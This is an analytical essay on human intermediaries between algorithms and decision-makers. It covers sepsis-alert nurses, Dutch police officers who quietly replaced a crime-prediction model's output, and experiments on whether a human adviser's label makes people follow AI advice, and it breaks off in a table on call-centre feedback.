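The nurse phrases "Are you thinking sepsis?" as a question because the nurse is not allowed to diagnose, but the aim is to get a decision from the physician immediately. The nurse then checks that the treatment happens. Clinicians at Duke believed that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up, not from missing the disease. If they were right, the nurse's later checks may matter more than anything said in the first call.

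The hospital's earlier alert shows why timing matters. For some high-risk patients it appeared on staff screens more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. A nurse can wait until the end of a resuscitation or a shift change. But the model already predicted well in a patient's first hour in the department, so nurses who waited for the record to fill up lost some of the time an early prediction gave them.

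### What the interviews can establish

The interviews show that the nurses did all this and that many people valued it, but they don't show that physicians made better decisions because of it. The nurses were more positive than the physicians. The nurses had received figures on the program's success, which several physicians were still asking for. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to design the program.

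The closest evidence to a comparison is that physicians preferred a call to the old pop-up alerts, which they were more likely to ignore. But the hospital had also replaced its scoring system with a new model that nurses thought was much more accurate, so any improvement in care could have come from the model alone.

Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether any improvement was due to the calls keeping sepsis fresh in physicians' minds rather than to the alerts themselves. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs, looking down, and waiting for their call. If that is how the program works, random reminder calls from a nurse might do nearly as much good, without a model or a patient record.

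A hospital could fairly easily test whether the nurses' reading of the record adds anything to the score. After opening the record and before telephoning, each nurse would write down whether the red card looked convincing. Of 100 red cards, about 20 would be correct. If the nurses found half the cards convincing and those 50 included ten of the 20 correct ones, reading the record would have added nothing. If those 50 included 18 of the correct ones, the nurses would know something that the score had missed and that would be worth telling a physician. The nurses would still call about every card, so no patient would miss a call because of the test.

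### Policy advisers who set the data aside

Advisers can also make sense of data but make little use of it when deciding what to do. Van Rij, Dekker and Meijer (2024), in *Integrating data, knowledge, and expertise for policy advice*, studied one of ten Dutch regional centres that help municipalities, the police and other bodies fight organised crime. Over 13 months, they did 19 interviews and observed 16 hours of meetings. The chain had one more link than Duke's. Analysts prepared the data, and policy advisers discussed the results and advised the organisations that could act. The typical product was a map of hotspots, much simpler than Duke's model.

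In one project, the centre looked for farm sheds where criminals might be making or storing drugs. Analysts mapped vulnerable areas using data from municipalities and the Chamber of Commerce. The advisers readily accepted such maps as a picture of the problem, especially where an area was too large to investigate by hand. When deciding which places to prioritise, advisers who knew an area combined the map with local knowledge, which they called "gut feeling".

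When choosing an intervention, the advisers gave the data little weight. Sometimes their organisation had no legal power to act, or the information was out of date. Some advisers feared that a crackdown would make people less willing to report crime. In one meeting, the analysis supported action, but the municipality had no money for it.

The advisers understood the map in all of these cases. The obstacles were mostly pragmatic in Carlile's sense, and a translator could not have made up for a missing budget by explaining the data better. Setting the data aside was also not always a mistake. An adviser who expected a crackdown to silence witnesses knew something that the map left out, but a simple count of how often advisers followed the data would not distinguish that case from the one where the money had run out.

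The analysts at the centre kept warning advisers not to take a signal too seriously, which was almost the opposite of the Duke nurses' task of getting busy physicians to take one seriously. In one meeting, participants reasoned that an area must be "colored red for a reason". An analyst replied that red meant an area was more vulnerable to organised crime, not that there was any, and that the differences between areas were not very large. This is translation at a semantic boundary, and it probably helped the advisers more than a better map would have.

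People at this centre had also shaped what the data meant before there was any output to explain. A project manager had decided which indicators should count most, and laughed when asked about it, saying that this sounded "almighty" but was true. Most of the advisers who later discussed the analyses had taken no part in such choices and did not question them. According to van Rij and colleagues, the results largely reflected the advisers' own local and expert knowledge, which looked objective when it came back to them. An adviser's gut feeling that agreed with the map was therefore weaker confirmation than it seemed, because similar hunches may have gone into making the map. The researchers did not measure whether the centre's advice helped uncover more crime. One analyst suggested that advisers were sometimes dissatisfied when an inspection found nothing unlawful, because both the data and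 their gut feeling had led them to expect something.

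## The case that the intermediary becomes a hidden decision-maker

On the third view, the intermediary ends up making the decision while the decision-maker believes the advice still comes from the algorithm. The most detailed evidence is a police study by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. The intermediaries, intelligence officers at a police station in a large Dutch city, at first copied out an algorithm's crime predictions but eventually left them out of their advice, and the managers who acted on that advice didn't notice.

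### The station and the system

Waardenburg did the fieldwork from October 2016 to April 2019. It included 565 hours of observing the intelligence officers, often from the next desk, and 47 management meetings. Waardenburg also did 33 interviews: 13 with police managers, eight with intelligence officers, seven with data scientists and five with patrol officers. Waardenburg did some of the intelligence work and eventually showed new officers how to use the system. The station had started using the system before the fieldwork began, so the account of the early days rests partly on people's memories.

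The police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, the data scientists assembled three years of data, split into two-week periods. Each line of data recorded whether a particular crime, such as burglary, had happened in a period, along with 47 predictors. Of these, 28 described past crime, such as the number of days since the last burglary, and 19 described the population and housing, such as the average house price.

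CAS used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate from this history how the predictors related to crime. Every week it produced a new map for each police station, colouring the squares with a raised risk, darker for higher risk. Users could view each four-hour block of the week separately.

Before CAS, the intelligence officers did low-status back-office work, searching police databases on behalf of colleagues who had no direct access. In 2015, evaluators from the Dutch police academy, who had followed a test of CAS in five cities, proposed giving the officers a bigger job. They would update predictions after local changes such as a burglar's arrest, add information such as the usual method of break-in, and explain why CAS had predicted a crime in a particular place.

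The police wanted sensemakers from the start, but they didn't expect the officers to learn how the system worked. One data scientist said that the officers "don't have to interpret model parameters or any kind of technical stuff" and would just get the maps.

### From long lists to a single slide

Police managers never really looked at the map and asked the intelligence officers for a weekly overview instead. To make one, an officer had to select each of the week's 42 time blocks for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and type what appeared into a Word document. One officer recalled that doing this properly took a day or two. The study calls the officers "messengers" at this stage.

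The finished list contained about 28 time blocks and 56 locations. The officers were afraid of leaving out a prediction that might come true, and one assumed that the managers "probably know what's behind the predictions". The managers did not know, and they found the lists too long and too vague. One admitted that managers were quick to ignore such predictions.

This apparent failure of the conduit view may have been a fault of the format. CAS already graded its squares by risk, so an officer could have passed on only the two highest-risk squares each week. That would have given the managers a short list without requiring the officer's judgement. Nobody at the station seems to have tried this.

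Instead, the officers set out to learn more about both the algorithm and police work. They made good progress with police work. They would print out a prediction, sit down with a patrol officer and ask who lived in the neighbourhood, what locks the doors had and how good the street lighting was. They also showed the managers several formats, and the managers answered, "give us as little as possible".

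The officers cut the 28 time blocks to five and the 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as one of burglary in a place with no burglaries the week before. They added details to the rest, such as "mainly student houses" or "outdated locks", and sometimes the name of a possible suspect. The study calls them "interpreters" at this second stage.

By then the officers were already making much of the decision, since there are 1,540 ways to pick two locations out of 56. If they had always picked the two with the highest risk, CAS would have made the choice, but they also used other criteria. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes two officers choosing between two locations that came up regularly and two that otherwise never did. They chose the new ones because they thought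 patrols would get bored with the usual places. Their reason was unrelated to where a burglary was most likely, though boredom may make patrols less effective.

The managers liked the shorter advice. During this period, the station won a national award for the largest fall in burglaries, 47% in a year. In internal messages, the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. They also began setting aside about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings for the intelligence officers' advice.

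Meanwhile the officers had made little progress in understanding CAS. The head of their department suggested that they use their own expertise, because "human intelligence is by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". The officers asked the local IT desk for their own Excel-based tool. It stored and labelled police reports and showed when past crimes had happened, but it made no predictions. The officers used it to form their own view of the week's problems. Sometimes they checked afterwards whether CAS's predictions matched, and one said that the problem was usually evident by then, so they no longer needed CAS that much.

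The fieldwork notes include an example of how much CAS and the officers' tool could differ. For home burglary, CAS flagged 12 hours of the week: Monday and Thursday from noon to four, and the first four hours of Sunday. The officers' tool flagged four separate hours, and only one of them, just after midnight on Sunday, was among CAS's 12.

At this last stage, which the study calls "curator", the officers presented a single slide with brief advice and no source. One slide recommended alcohol and drug tests for drivers on weekend nights at certain locations. Managers checked their phones during the explanations and then, according to the officers, nearly always did what the slide advised. The study doesn't count how often they did.

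### What the managers thought they were following

The curators' practice can be called undisclosed substitution, because the intermediary replaces the algorithm's output while the decision-maker still believes the advice came from the algorithm. In an open override, the intermediary would have told the managers that CAS pointed to one neighbourhood and the officers preferred another.

The intelligence officers deliberately kept the change from the managers. "We should keep these choices away from police management," the head of intelligence said at a department meeting, because managers only needed a clear recommendation. This was partly good service, since the managers had asked for brevity and disliked the technology. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The officers also don't seem to have said anything false, since the slide about alcohol tests presented the advice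 as the intelligence department's own.

Still, the managers had good reason to think CAS was behind it. They had given the officers time in their meetings to "make crime predictions more central". In one email, managers announced they were sending a specialised team to an area for two weeks "based on the home and car burglary predictions". The data scientists also believed the officers were still making their predictions useful to the police.

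Some managers gave the advice weight because of where they thought it came from. One said that people who knew about CAS had thought about the recommendation, so he expected it to have added value. Other managers may not have cared about the source, which might not matter much if the advice is good.

In their 2018 paper, Waardenburg and colleagues found that the police came to believe more strongly that algorithmic decisions were better than human ones, even as the intelligence officers' own judgement increasingly shaped the advice. One patrol officer had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded "that machine must really be a monster". Another trusted the data over the local neighbourhood officer, whom the patrol officer considered "somehow subjective" and driven by an agenda, but the advice based on that data also reflected an intelligence officer's judgement.

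The paper bases this claim on 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews, and the researchers did not measure anyone's trust at two points in time. But there is reason to expect such an effect, because people who see only a system's corrected output tend to overestimate the system. CAS sometimes predicted car break-ins in places where, according to the officers, cars were not allowed, and the intelligence officers removed predictions that looked absurd before anyone else saw them.

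The officers also added things that the developers had deliberately left out. The police had decided to keep data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. In March 2026 the Dutch justice minister assured parliament that CAS's outputs concerned areas, never people, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the lower house's record of written answers.

At a briefing in June 2018, patrol officers saw a slide that showed a prediction of public nuisance together with a named suspect. An intelligence officer had found the suspect in the police databases and added him by hand. Several patrol officers objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". The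 patrol officers seem to have had no way to tell from the slide which part came from the model and which from a colleague's search.

### Could anyone have explained the predictions?

*In the Land of the Blind* attributes the substitution to opacity. According to the paper, an "impassable" boundary kept the officers from translating the predictions, so they replaced them.

The officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red. The data scientists answered that the algorithm did not easily display this, and claimed that the mathematics "probably extends beyond human reasoning". They sent a list of the variables, but it did not show which ones mattered for a particular square. One officer would have settled for much less than a full explanation, saying, "Even if it's only a top three, that's already something."

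CAS could have supplied a top three. Logistic regression is among the easiest models to take apart, because it adds up a separate contribution from each predictor. If p is the probability of a burglary, the model calculates

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

The left-hand side is the "log-odds", which rises as p rises. Each x is the value of a predictor in that square, and each b is a fixed weight that the model has learned. To see what made a square stand out, one can compare it with a square that has the average value on every predictor. The contribution of any one predictor is then

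b × (value in this square − average value)

Suppose the weight for burglaries in the last two weeks is 0.4 and the average is 0.5 burglaries per square. A square with four burglaries gets a contribution of 0.4 × 3.5 = +1.4. A square with none gets 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2.

Here are two invented squares. To keep the example short, only four predictors differ from the average.

| Predictor | Square A | Square B |
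|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in the last two weeks | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Days since the last burglary | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average house price | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Number of addresses | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Total | +2.0 | +2.0 |

If the average square has log-odds of −3, a probability of about 5%, both of these squares have log-odds of −1, or about 27%. CAS would give them the same colour, but the risk in square A comes entirely from recent burglaries, while square B has had none lately and is coloured that way because it has many expensive homes.

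The two squares call for different responses. In square A, a patrol over the next few days makes sense because somebody seems to be committing crimes there now. In square B, the risk will be about the same next month, and police can't park a car there indefinitely, so advising residents to buy better locks would probably do more good. One of the intelligence officers made the same distinction when explaining why the reasons mattered, saying that police should drive around if the reason was a history of crime and warn residents if it was a wealthy population.

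The officers deleted burglary predictions for places without a burglary the week before. In this example, they would have deleted square B and might well have kept square A, although the model rates them as equally risky. CAS had already taken the lack of recent burglaries into account when it coloured square B, so the officers' filter added no new information. If the managers could only send patrols, dropping B was defensible, but nobody would then have told its residents about the locks.

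Such a breakdown has limits as an explanation. Some of the 47 predictors carry nearly the same information, such as the number of recent burglaries and the days since the last one, and the model may divide the credit between them somewhat arbitrarily. Totals for whole groups of predictors are usually steadier. In the example, crime history contributes +2.0 in square A and −0.5 in square B, while housing contributes 0 in A and +2.5 in B. Those totals would have been enough to answer the officer's question about which response to recommend.

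The breakdown also explains only why the model made its prediction, not why the crime happens. An expensive neighbourhood may have more burglaries because there is more to steal or because its residents are away more often, and the weights can't show which. The evaluators had asked the officers for causes, which a patrol officer who knew the street might have provided but no version of this model could have.

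### How much of the opacity was organisational

The study acknowledges that CAS was a relatively simple learning algorithm but calls it opaque in practice, even to its developers, because the dataset was large and CAS automatically generated many predictions each week. But "impassable" is too strong for this system, because a computer that can calculate thousands of probabilities can also store the 47 terms behind each one.

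Much of the difficulty was organisational. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year. They thought that knowledge from machine learning should develop away from ordinary police work, and from the start that the officers needed only the maps. The officers' job required little education and no knowledge of technology, so they could not have told the data scientists that the workings of a logistic regression are quite easy to inspect.

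The officers' attempts to report errors went no better. When people come home at six and find they have been burgled, the police report gives a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers worked out from the reports that CAS probably used only the starting time, which would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. Spreading that burglary evenly over the ten hours would put 40% of it between eight and noon, 40% between noon and four, and 20% between four and six. When the officers proposed a different calculation, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

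If the officers were right about the starting times, they had found a flaw, but two meetings a year were not enough to get it fixed. They later added a calculation based on the full periods to their own tool. They made that part of the substitution less because of opacity than because nobody would accept a sensible correction.

Making the model transparent might not have kept the officers following its predictions either. An officer who learned that a red square rested mostly on house prices might have deleted it with more confidence. The officers had other reasons to prefer their own advice. Their databases held more information than CAS did, their boss encouraged them, and the managers had started to treat them as partners. One officer said, "We are a department and we have something to say too."

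Researchers could have tested the opacity explanation when CAS was later simplified. According to the justice minister's answer to parliament, the system used neighbourhood statistics only through 2022. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2025), the Dutch government's public description of the system, lists just two kinds of indicator, which are recent incidents in or around a square and known suspects living nearby. An officer could explain a prediction from that model in one sentence. If opacity had driven the substitution, officers should have gone back to the predictions after 2022, whereas the simpler model should have made little difference if the causes were status and better data. There seems to be no published study of what they did.

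### Whether the officers' advice was any better

The study did not measure whether the officers' recommendations were better than the system's. The officers may have improved on CAS considerably, or they may have rejected good predictions in favour of hunches, and either would be consistent with everything Waardenburg saw.

The intermediaries did have some information that CAS lacked. They read reports that CAS didn't use, and they could find out that a burglar was now in custody. But they based some of their changes on recent burglary counts that CAS already had, and they chose fresh locations to keep patrols interested rather than to improve accuracy.

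The 47% fall in burglaries doesn't settle the question, because nobody has established what caused the fall. The study mentions that burglars may have been moving to cybercrime. The figure also comes from a station that won an award for the largest fall, and the winner of such an award has probably had some luck, or an unusually bad year before. Even if the advice did reduce burglary, the officers were already deleting and editing predictions when burglaries fell, so the figure can't show whether the model or the officers were responsible.

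The police could have run a fair test. Each week the officers could have written down their own two locations next to the two that CAS rated highest, and tossed a coin to decide which pair the managers would see. The police could have compared total burglaries in the "officer" weeks and the "CAS" weeks. Checking which pair was right more often would have been misleading, since a successful patrol prevents the burglary that would have counted as a hit. One station would probably have had too few burglaries for a clear answer, but the police had well over a hundred stations.

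This kind of evaluation is much harder when intermediaries replace an algorithm's output with their own judgment and don't disclose it, because an organisation that doesn't know when people are using its algorithm can't judge how useful it is. CAS was in use nationwide by 2019. According to *Predictive policing*, an article about two Dutch systems, this made the Netherlands the first country to deploy predictive policing on a national scale.

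The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025. The minister told parliament that CAS had made a positive contribution in various teams, but that its exact operational value had been unclear. He said it no longer met current standards and was not worth the effort of repairing. He attributed the uncertainty about its value to the general difficulty of measuring prevention and did not mention substitution.

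Substitution may well have contributed. Waardenburg also attended 14 regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers, and near the end of the fieldwork the officers there agreed that they needed to replace the predictions. If officers at many stations did replace them, a comparison of crime rates with and without CAS would partly have measured the officers' own judgement.

The official description of CAS does not reveal this. In the Algorithm Register, the entry for "human intervention" says that staff combined the system's outcomes with other police information and turned them into a recommendation, which reads as a safeguard against blindly following a machine. The entry describes the officers' second stage fairly well, but by the third stage they often had no CAS outcome to combine with the other information.

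The officers could have prevented most of this by adding one line to the slide, saying whether the CAS output supported what they were presenting, contradicted it or had not been used. The line would have been short enough even for managers who wanted as little information as possible. But it would also have shown how seldom the officers used the system, which was the reason they were in the meeting.

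### Where else to expect it

All of this comes from one station, with an intelligence department of about 15 people. *In the Land of the Blind* names several features of the police that may have encouraged the substitution. Dutch police managers prized brevity and action and did not ask for reasons, whereas radiologists might want as much evidence as possible. The organisation was also hierarchical and kept its departments apart. The study recommends close monitoring and clear limits on what brokers may change, and warns that free access to data can lead them to trust their own reading over the algorithm's.

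The nurses at Duke also had wide access to data, but they had much less room to replace the score. Each red card concerned one patient, so a nurse could not quietly swap it for another, and the physician could check on the patient at the bedside. The intelligence officers, by contrast, chose two places out of dozens. A manager who sent a team to one of them could not know about the other 54, or what would have happened there.

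Later research has not closely replicated the Dutch study, but it shows that people can set an algorithm's output aside openly. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of American caseworkers discussing whether the state should intervene in a family. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. This selective use of the algorithm falls somewhere between the intelligence officers' second and third stages. But the caseworkers had the scores in front of them as they talked, so everyone in the discussion could see when the group ignored one.

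The advisers on organised crime whom van Rij and colleagues studied were similarly open about setting the output aside, since analysts took part in their meetings. In both cases the people who set the output aside had seen it, whereas the Dutch police managers saw only its replacement.

Intermediaries can also conceal an algorithm's decision behind their own reasons. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions*, a trade-press article by researchers, published by Recruiting News Network, describes loan officers who had to pass on an AI system's decisions and gave their own explanations for them, hoping customers would find these plausible. In the Dutch police, by contrast, the advice came from the intermediaries but drew its authority from the algorithm.

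The customers often realized something was wrong, because the explanations did not fit their finances and the loan officers sounded unsure when asked a follow-up question. Some customers moved to another bank. They could check the explanations against their own finances, which they knew well, and had a strong interest in doing so. The police managers were looking at their phones and had less to check the slide against.

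## Does a human voice make people follow algorithmic advice?

Police managers in the Dutch study ignored an algorithm's lists and acted on a colleague's slide. The slide was shorter than the lists, made different recommendations and came from people the managers knew, and any of these differences could explain why they followed it. To isolate the effect of the messenger, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only who appears to give it.

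### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Most experiments on this question present advice as coming from either a person or an algorithm, and their results conflict. Some researchers find algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow advice because it comes from an algorithm. Others find algorithm appreciation, where people give the same advice more weight if they think an algorithm produced it.

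In the best-known paper on algorithm aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even though the algorithm was more accurate. In the control conditions, participants chose the algorithm more often than the human. Logg and colleagues point out that this finding is narrower than the general distrust of algorithms the paper is reputed to show.

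In a weight-guessing experiment, Logg and colleagues found that people followed advice more closely when it was attributed to an algorithm. Everyone saw the same estimate, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, which was one pound off the true weight. Participants moved 45% of the way towards it when the label mentioned an algorithm, and 30% when the label mentioned only other people. Both labels were truthful, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of a similar experiment, expected the opposite.

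The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. It also didn't extend to national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Many workplace decision-makers are probably more like these professionals than like people guessing weights online.

Researchers now mostly accept both findings and look for the conditions that produce each. Logg and Schlund proposed in a 2024 preprint that the conflict comes from comparing hypothetical questions with real judgments. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, published in Management Science, describes other conditions. Greiner and colleagues found that people estimating Airbnb prices used an algorithm's advice more when told it incorporated human expertise. In a field experiment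 by Xu and colleagues, more than 11,000 truck drivers engaged less with a voice chatbot when it disclosed that it was a chatbot, but the drop was smaller when it used interjections and filler words, as a person would.

Greiner's result comes closest to the case of an intermediary. Few experiments test advice from a person working with an algorithm, and the most detailed one took place in a bank.

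### Twenty-seven bankers and an AI

One of Germany's largest savings banks was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Yang, Bauer and colleagues used this plan to study two-stage advice in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025). Bankers first revised an AI's assessments, and customers then received the results.

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending site. It estimated the chance of default from seven facts about each loan, such as the loan's size, interest rate and the borrower's income. It predicted correctly for 73% of loans outside its training data. The system converted each estimate into one of seven risk levels and a recommendation to invest or not.

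In September 2021, each of 27 bankers from two branches judged ten loans, once alone and once after seeing the AI's risk level. They didn't see its recommendation, so they had to reach their own. Bankers earned ten euros for each correct recommendation out of two drawn at random. They had the same seven facts as the AI and never met the borrowers, so they could add only their experience.

The bankers moved towards the AI's recommendations, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. On average they were three percentage points less accurate than the AI, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). This doesn't prove that they were equally accurate, because the range calculated from the p-value shows that the data are consistent with the bankers being anywhere from about eight points worse to about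 two points better.

For the second stage, the researchers picked ten of the loans and used the bankers' most common answer for each. About 11 bankers had judged each loan, so the advice that customers took to be one banker's was drawn from the answers of several. The bankers' answers and the AI's were each right for seven of the ten loans. They differed on the investment decision for two loans and on the risk level for six, leaving four loans with identical advice.

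### What the customers did

Between October and November 2021, research assistants approached 137 customers in the two branches. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of the ten loans, received advice, and decided again. At least one in ten customers would be chosen by lottery to receive the real outcome of one of their decisions. The researchers dropped seven customers who gave the same answer to every question.

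The researchers assigned the customers at random to one of three descriptions of the adviser:

- 45 customers heard that the advice came from an AI, and got the AI's advice.
- 42 heard that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI, and got the bankers' revised advice.
- 43 heard that it came from a banker, and got the same revised advice without learning about the AI.

On the four loans with identical advice, 79.2% of final decisions matched the advice when it came from a banker with an AI, compared with 68.3% when it came from an AI alone. These figures include customers who had agreed with the advice from the start, so Yang and colleagues also ran a regression over all ten loans that controlled for each customer's first decision, age and attitude to risk, and for differences in the advice. The estimated effect of the banker was 15.5 percentage points.

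The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Yang and colleagues report.

| Comparison | Difference in decisions matching the advice (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Banker with AI, compared with AI | +15.5 | +6 to +25 |
| The same, riskier loans only | +21.3 | +10 to +33 |
| The same, safer loans only | +9.4 | −3 to +22 |
| Banker with AI, compared with banker | −5.4 | −13 to +2 |

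The experiment had about 40 customers in each group, too few to distinguish an effect of six points, which would matter little to most banks, from one of 25, which would be very large.

### Did customers expect better advice?

Adding a banker to the AI made the advice considerably more persuasive, but customers don't seem to have been persuaded because they thought two advisers would catch each other's mistakes. If they had been, hiding the AI should have made them follow the advice less, since they would have thought it came from only one adviser. Instead, customers who heard only about a banker followed the same advice slightly more often, though the difference could easily be chance. The interval in the table allows for an advantage of only about two points from mentioning the AI.

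On this evidence, a banker who uses an AI has little reason to hide it from customers.

The comparison is flawed because customers who heard about the AI also heard that it was about 70% accurate, while those who heard about a banker alone got no accuracy figure. They heard instead that the banker had drawn on experience and had a financial interest in the customer investing well. If 70% sounded unimpressive, the figure could have hidden a real benefit from combining the banker and the AI.

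The comparison also can't rule out that customers thought bankers gave better advice than AIs. To test that, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment with 100 German speakers in the summer of 2024 and analysed the responses of 87. Everyone got the same advice on the same ten loans. They told one group that the advice came from an AI, the other that it came from a banker working with an AI, and both that it was right about 70% of the time.

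Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed that an AI would be close to 70% accurate on average, and their guess for a banker was significantly lower. They still followed the advice more often when a banker was involved, in 71% of decisions compared with 65% without one. The regression estimate of this difference was 7.1 percentage points, less than half the figure from the bank, but the two samples are too small to conclude that the effects differ.

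### Emotional trust

Yang and colleagues explain their results with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. In this theory, people follow a "central route" when they weigh the content of a message and a "peripheral route" when they respond to cues such as how they feel about its source. They are supposed to rely more on these cues when a decision is complex or uncertain.

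The stronger effect on riskier loans seems to fit the theory, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The two estimates are 12 points apart, and that gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, assuming the estimates are independent. Only one estimate is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they differ.

In the online experiment, the researchers asked participants about five possible reasons for following the advice, including cognitive trust (confidence in the adviser's competence) and emotional trust (closer to feeling comfortable relying on the adviser). Only emotional trust fitted the theory. Among people who had been unsure of their first decisions, those with a banker reported more emotional trust, and people who reported more of it followed the advice more often.

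There are several reasons to treat this as a promising idea rather than an established explanation:

- With five measures, the chance that at least one will show a spurious effect is much higher than the usual 5%. It would be about 23% if the measures were independent.
- The three questions on cognitive trust agreed poorly with each other, and the researchers dropped one. A poor measure of confidence in the adviser's competence could easily miss a real effect.
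- Participants answered the trust questions after making their decisions, so some may have reported trusting the adviser because they had already followed the advice.
- Adding emotional trust to the regression reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, which leaves most of it unexplained.

Another experiment, reported in *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024), suggests that people can trust a human adviser more without following the advice more. Participants read about a difficult legal case, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. They said how strongly they supported each side, read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and answered again.

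The human and AI advisers moved opinion about equally. In the parole case, an argument in favour raised support by about 5 points on a 100-point scale and an argument against lowered it by about 9, with no sign of a difference between the two advisers. But participants approved of the human more, and in a second study, where each participant heard from both advisers, they also trusted the human more. The gap was small for trust in the adviser's performance (3.47 for the human and 3.14 for the AI) and much larger for moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity and good intentions (3.48 and 2.54).

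The first study found no correlation between how much people approved of an adviser and how far they moved in response to the advice, so the two seem to have been largely separate. In the bank, by contrast, people's feelings about the person delivering the advice seem to have affected decisions.

One possible reason for the difference is that Aydin and Malle's advisers gave arguments, which readers could judge for themselves. The bank's customers got only a recommendation and a risk level, so they had little to go on apart from the source. If so, the mere presence of a human matters most when the intermediary gives little explanation. At Duke, for example, hearing from a human nurse would sway the physician less if the nurse gave reasons to suspect sepsis than if the nurse only read out the risk category. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

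### From bank customers to managers

In the second stage, customers read a description of the adviser and saw the advice on a screen. No banker spoke to them, so the experiment tested the effect of a human label. A real intermediary can answer questions, sound confident or hesitant, and notice when the listener has misunderstood. This could increase the effect, but it could also reduce it, as when the loan officers in the previous section sounded unsure about reasons they had made up.

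Customers also differ from managers. The customers were investing money the researchers had given them in a product they had never used, on the advice of someone they would probably never meet. A manager usually knows the business better than these customers knew the product, and has to answer for the result. If emotional trust matters mainly when people are unsure, an experienced manager may respond less to a human label than a customer does.

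Timing may matter too. The customers made their decisions a year before ChatGPT's release, when few of them could have had much experience taking advice from an AI. Growing familiarity with AI advice could explain the smaller effect in the 2024 experiment, but that experiment also differed in participants, stakes and wording.

The bank result challenges Logg and Schlund's distinction between hypothetical questions and real judgments. The customers could win real money through their decisions, and they still followed the AI less than they followed the banker with the AI.

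### A persuasive label on bad advice

Customers who heard that a banker had worked with the AI earned more after receiving advice. Yang and colleagues estimated the gain at 44.9%, nearly all of it from the riskier loans. The percentage comes from a regression on the logarithm of each payoff plus one euro, which gives heavy weight to decisions that paid nothing.

Suppose that investing in a loan that defaults loses the whole €100, while declining it keeps the money. If a better-advised group avoided eight such losses in every 100 decisions, the average logarithm would rise by

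0.08 × ln(101) ≈ 0.37

which is the size of the estimated effect. But the group's average payoff would rise by only €8. The customers probably did gain from following the advice, though not by anything like 45% in euros.

They gained because the advice was usually right. Let q be the share of recommendations that are correct, and d the number of extra decisions in every 100 that match the advice because of the human label. If the extra matches fall evenly on good and bad recommendations, the number of correct decisions changes by

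d × q − d × (1 − q) = d × (2q − 1)

With d = 15 and q = 0.7, customers make six more correct decisions in every 100. If the model gets worse and only 40% of its recommendations are correct, the same label leads to three more wrong decisions in every 100. Yang and colleagues also warn that a human in the process can lead people to rely too much on poor advice.

The customers could not have known that the bankers had not improved the AI's accuracy. A human label is useful information if the human has checked the advice and can spot errors. If the label persuades people regardless, an organisation could add a banker's name to any output and get more people to follow it.

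### Stating the accuracy instead

An organisation that wants people to follow good advice could also tell them how accurate the advice is. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) used the judge-advisor method to compare advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Only some participants learned how accurate their source was.

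Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but didn't use advice from them any more than advice from the other sources. When participants saw accuracy figures, they used every kind of advice more, and they used the more accurate sources most, whether human or not.

Cillo's and Yang's results both suggest that people won't necessarily follow combined advice from a human and an algorithm just because they expect it to be more accurate. The results conflict on whether people follow combined advice more than advice from an algorithm alone. The difference could come from the task, since people may need more reassurance when deciding whether to risk money than when revising an estimate. It could also be partly due to chance, given the size of the bank experiment.

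Accuracy figures have an advantage over a human label because they increase the use of good advice more than the use of bad advice. But someone has to measure the accuracy and tell the decision-makers. At Duke, several physicians were still asking how well Sepsis Watch was performing.

### Managers who deliver an AI's feedback

Experiments on staff feedback are closer to ordinary working life. In them, an AI assesses an employee's work and suggests improvements, and the employee decides what to change. The feedback comes either openly from the AI or through a manager.

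Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated the effect of who wrote the feedback from the effect of who employees were told had written it. For a month, 265 new employees at an Asian finance company's call centre, which chased overdue loan payments, received a daily email that highlighted mistakes in their calls and suggested better wording. Either an AI or an experienced manager wrote the email. Regardless of which had written it, the email named either the AI system or "a manager in the quality control department" as its source, so about half the employees were told the wrong source.

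The table shows how much money the average employee in each group collected per day, in local currency.

| | Email named a manager | Email named the AI |
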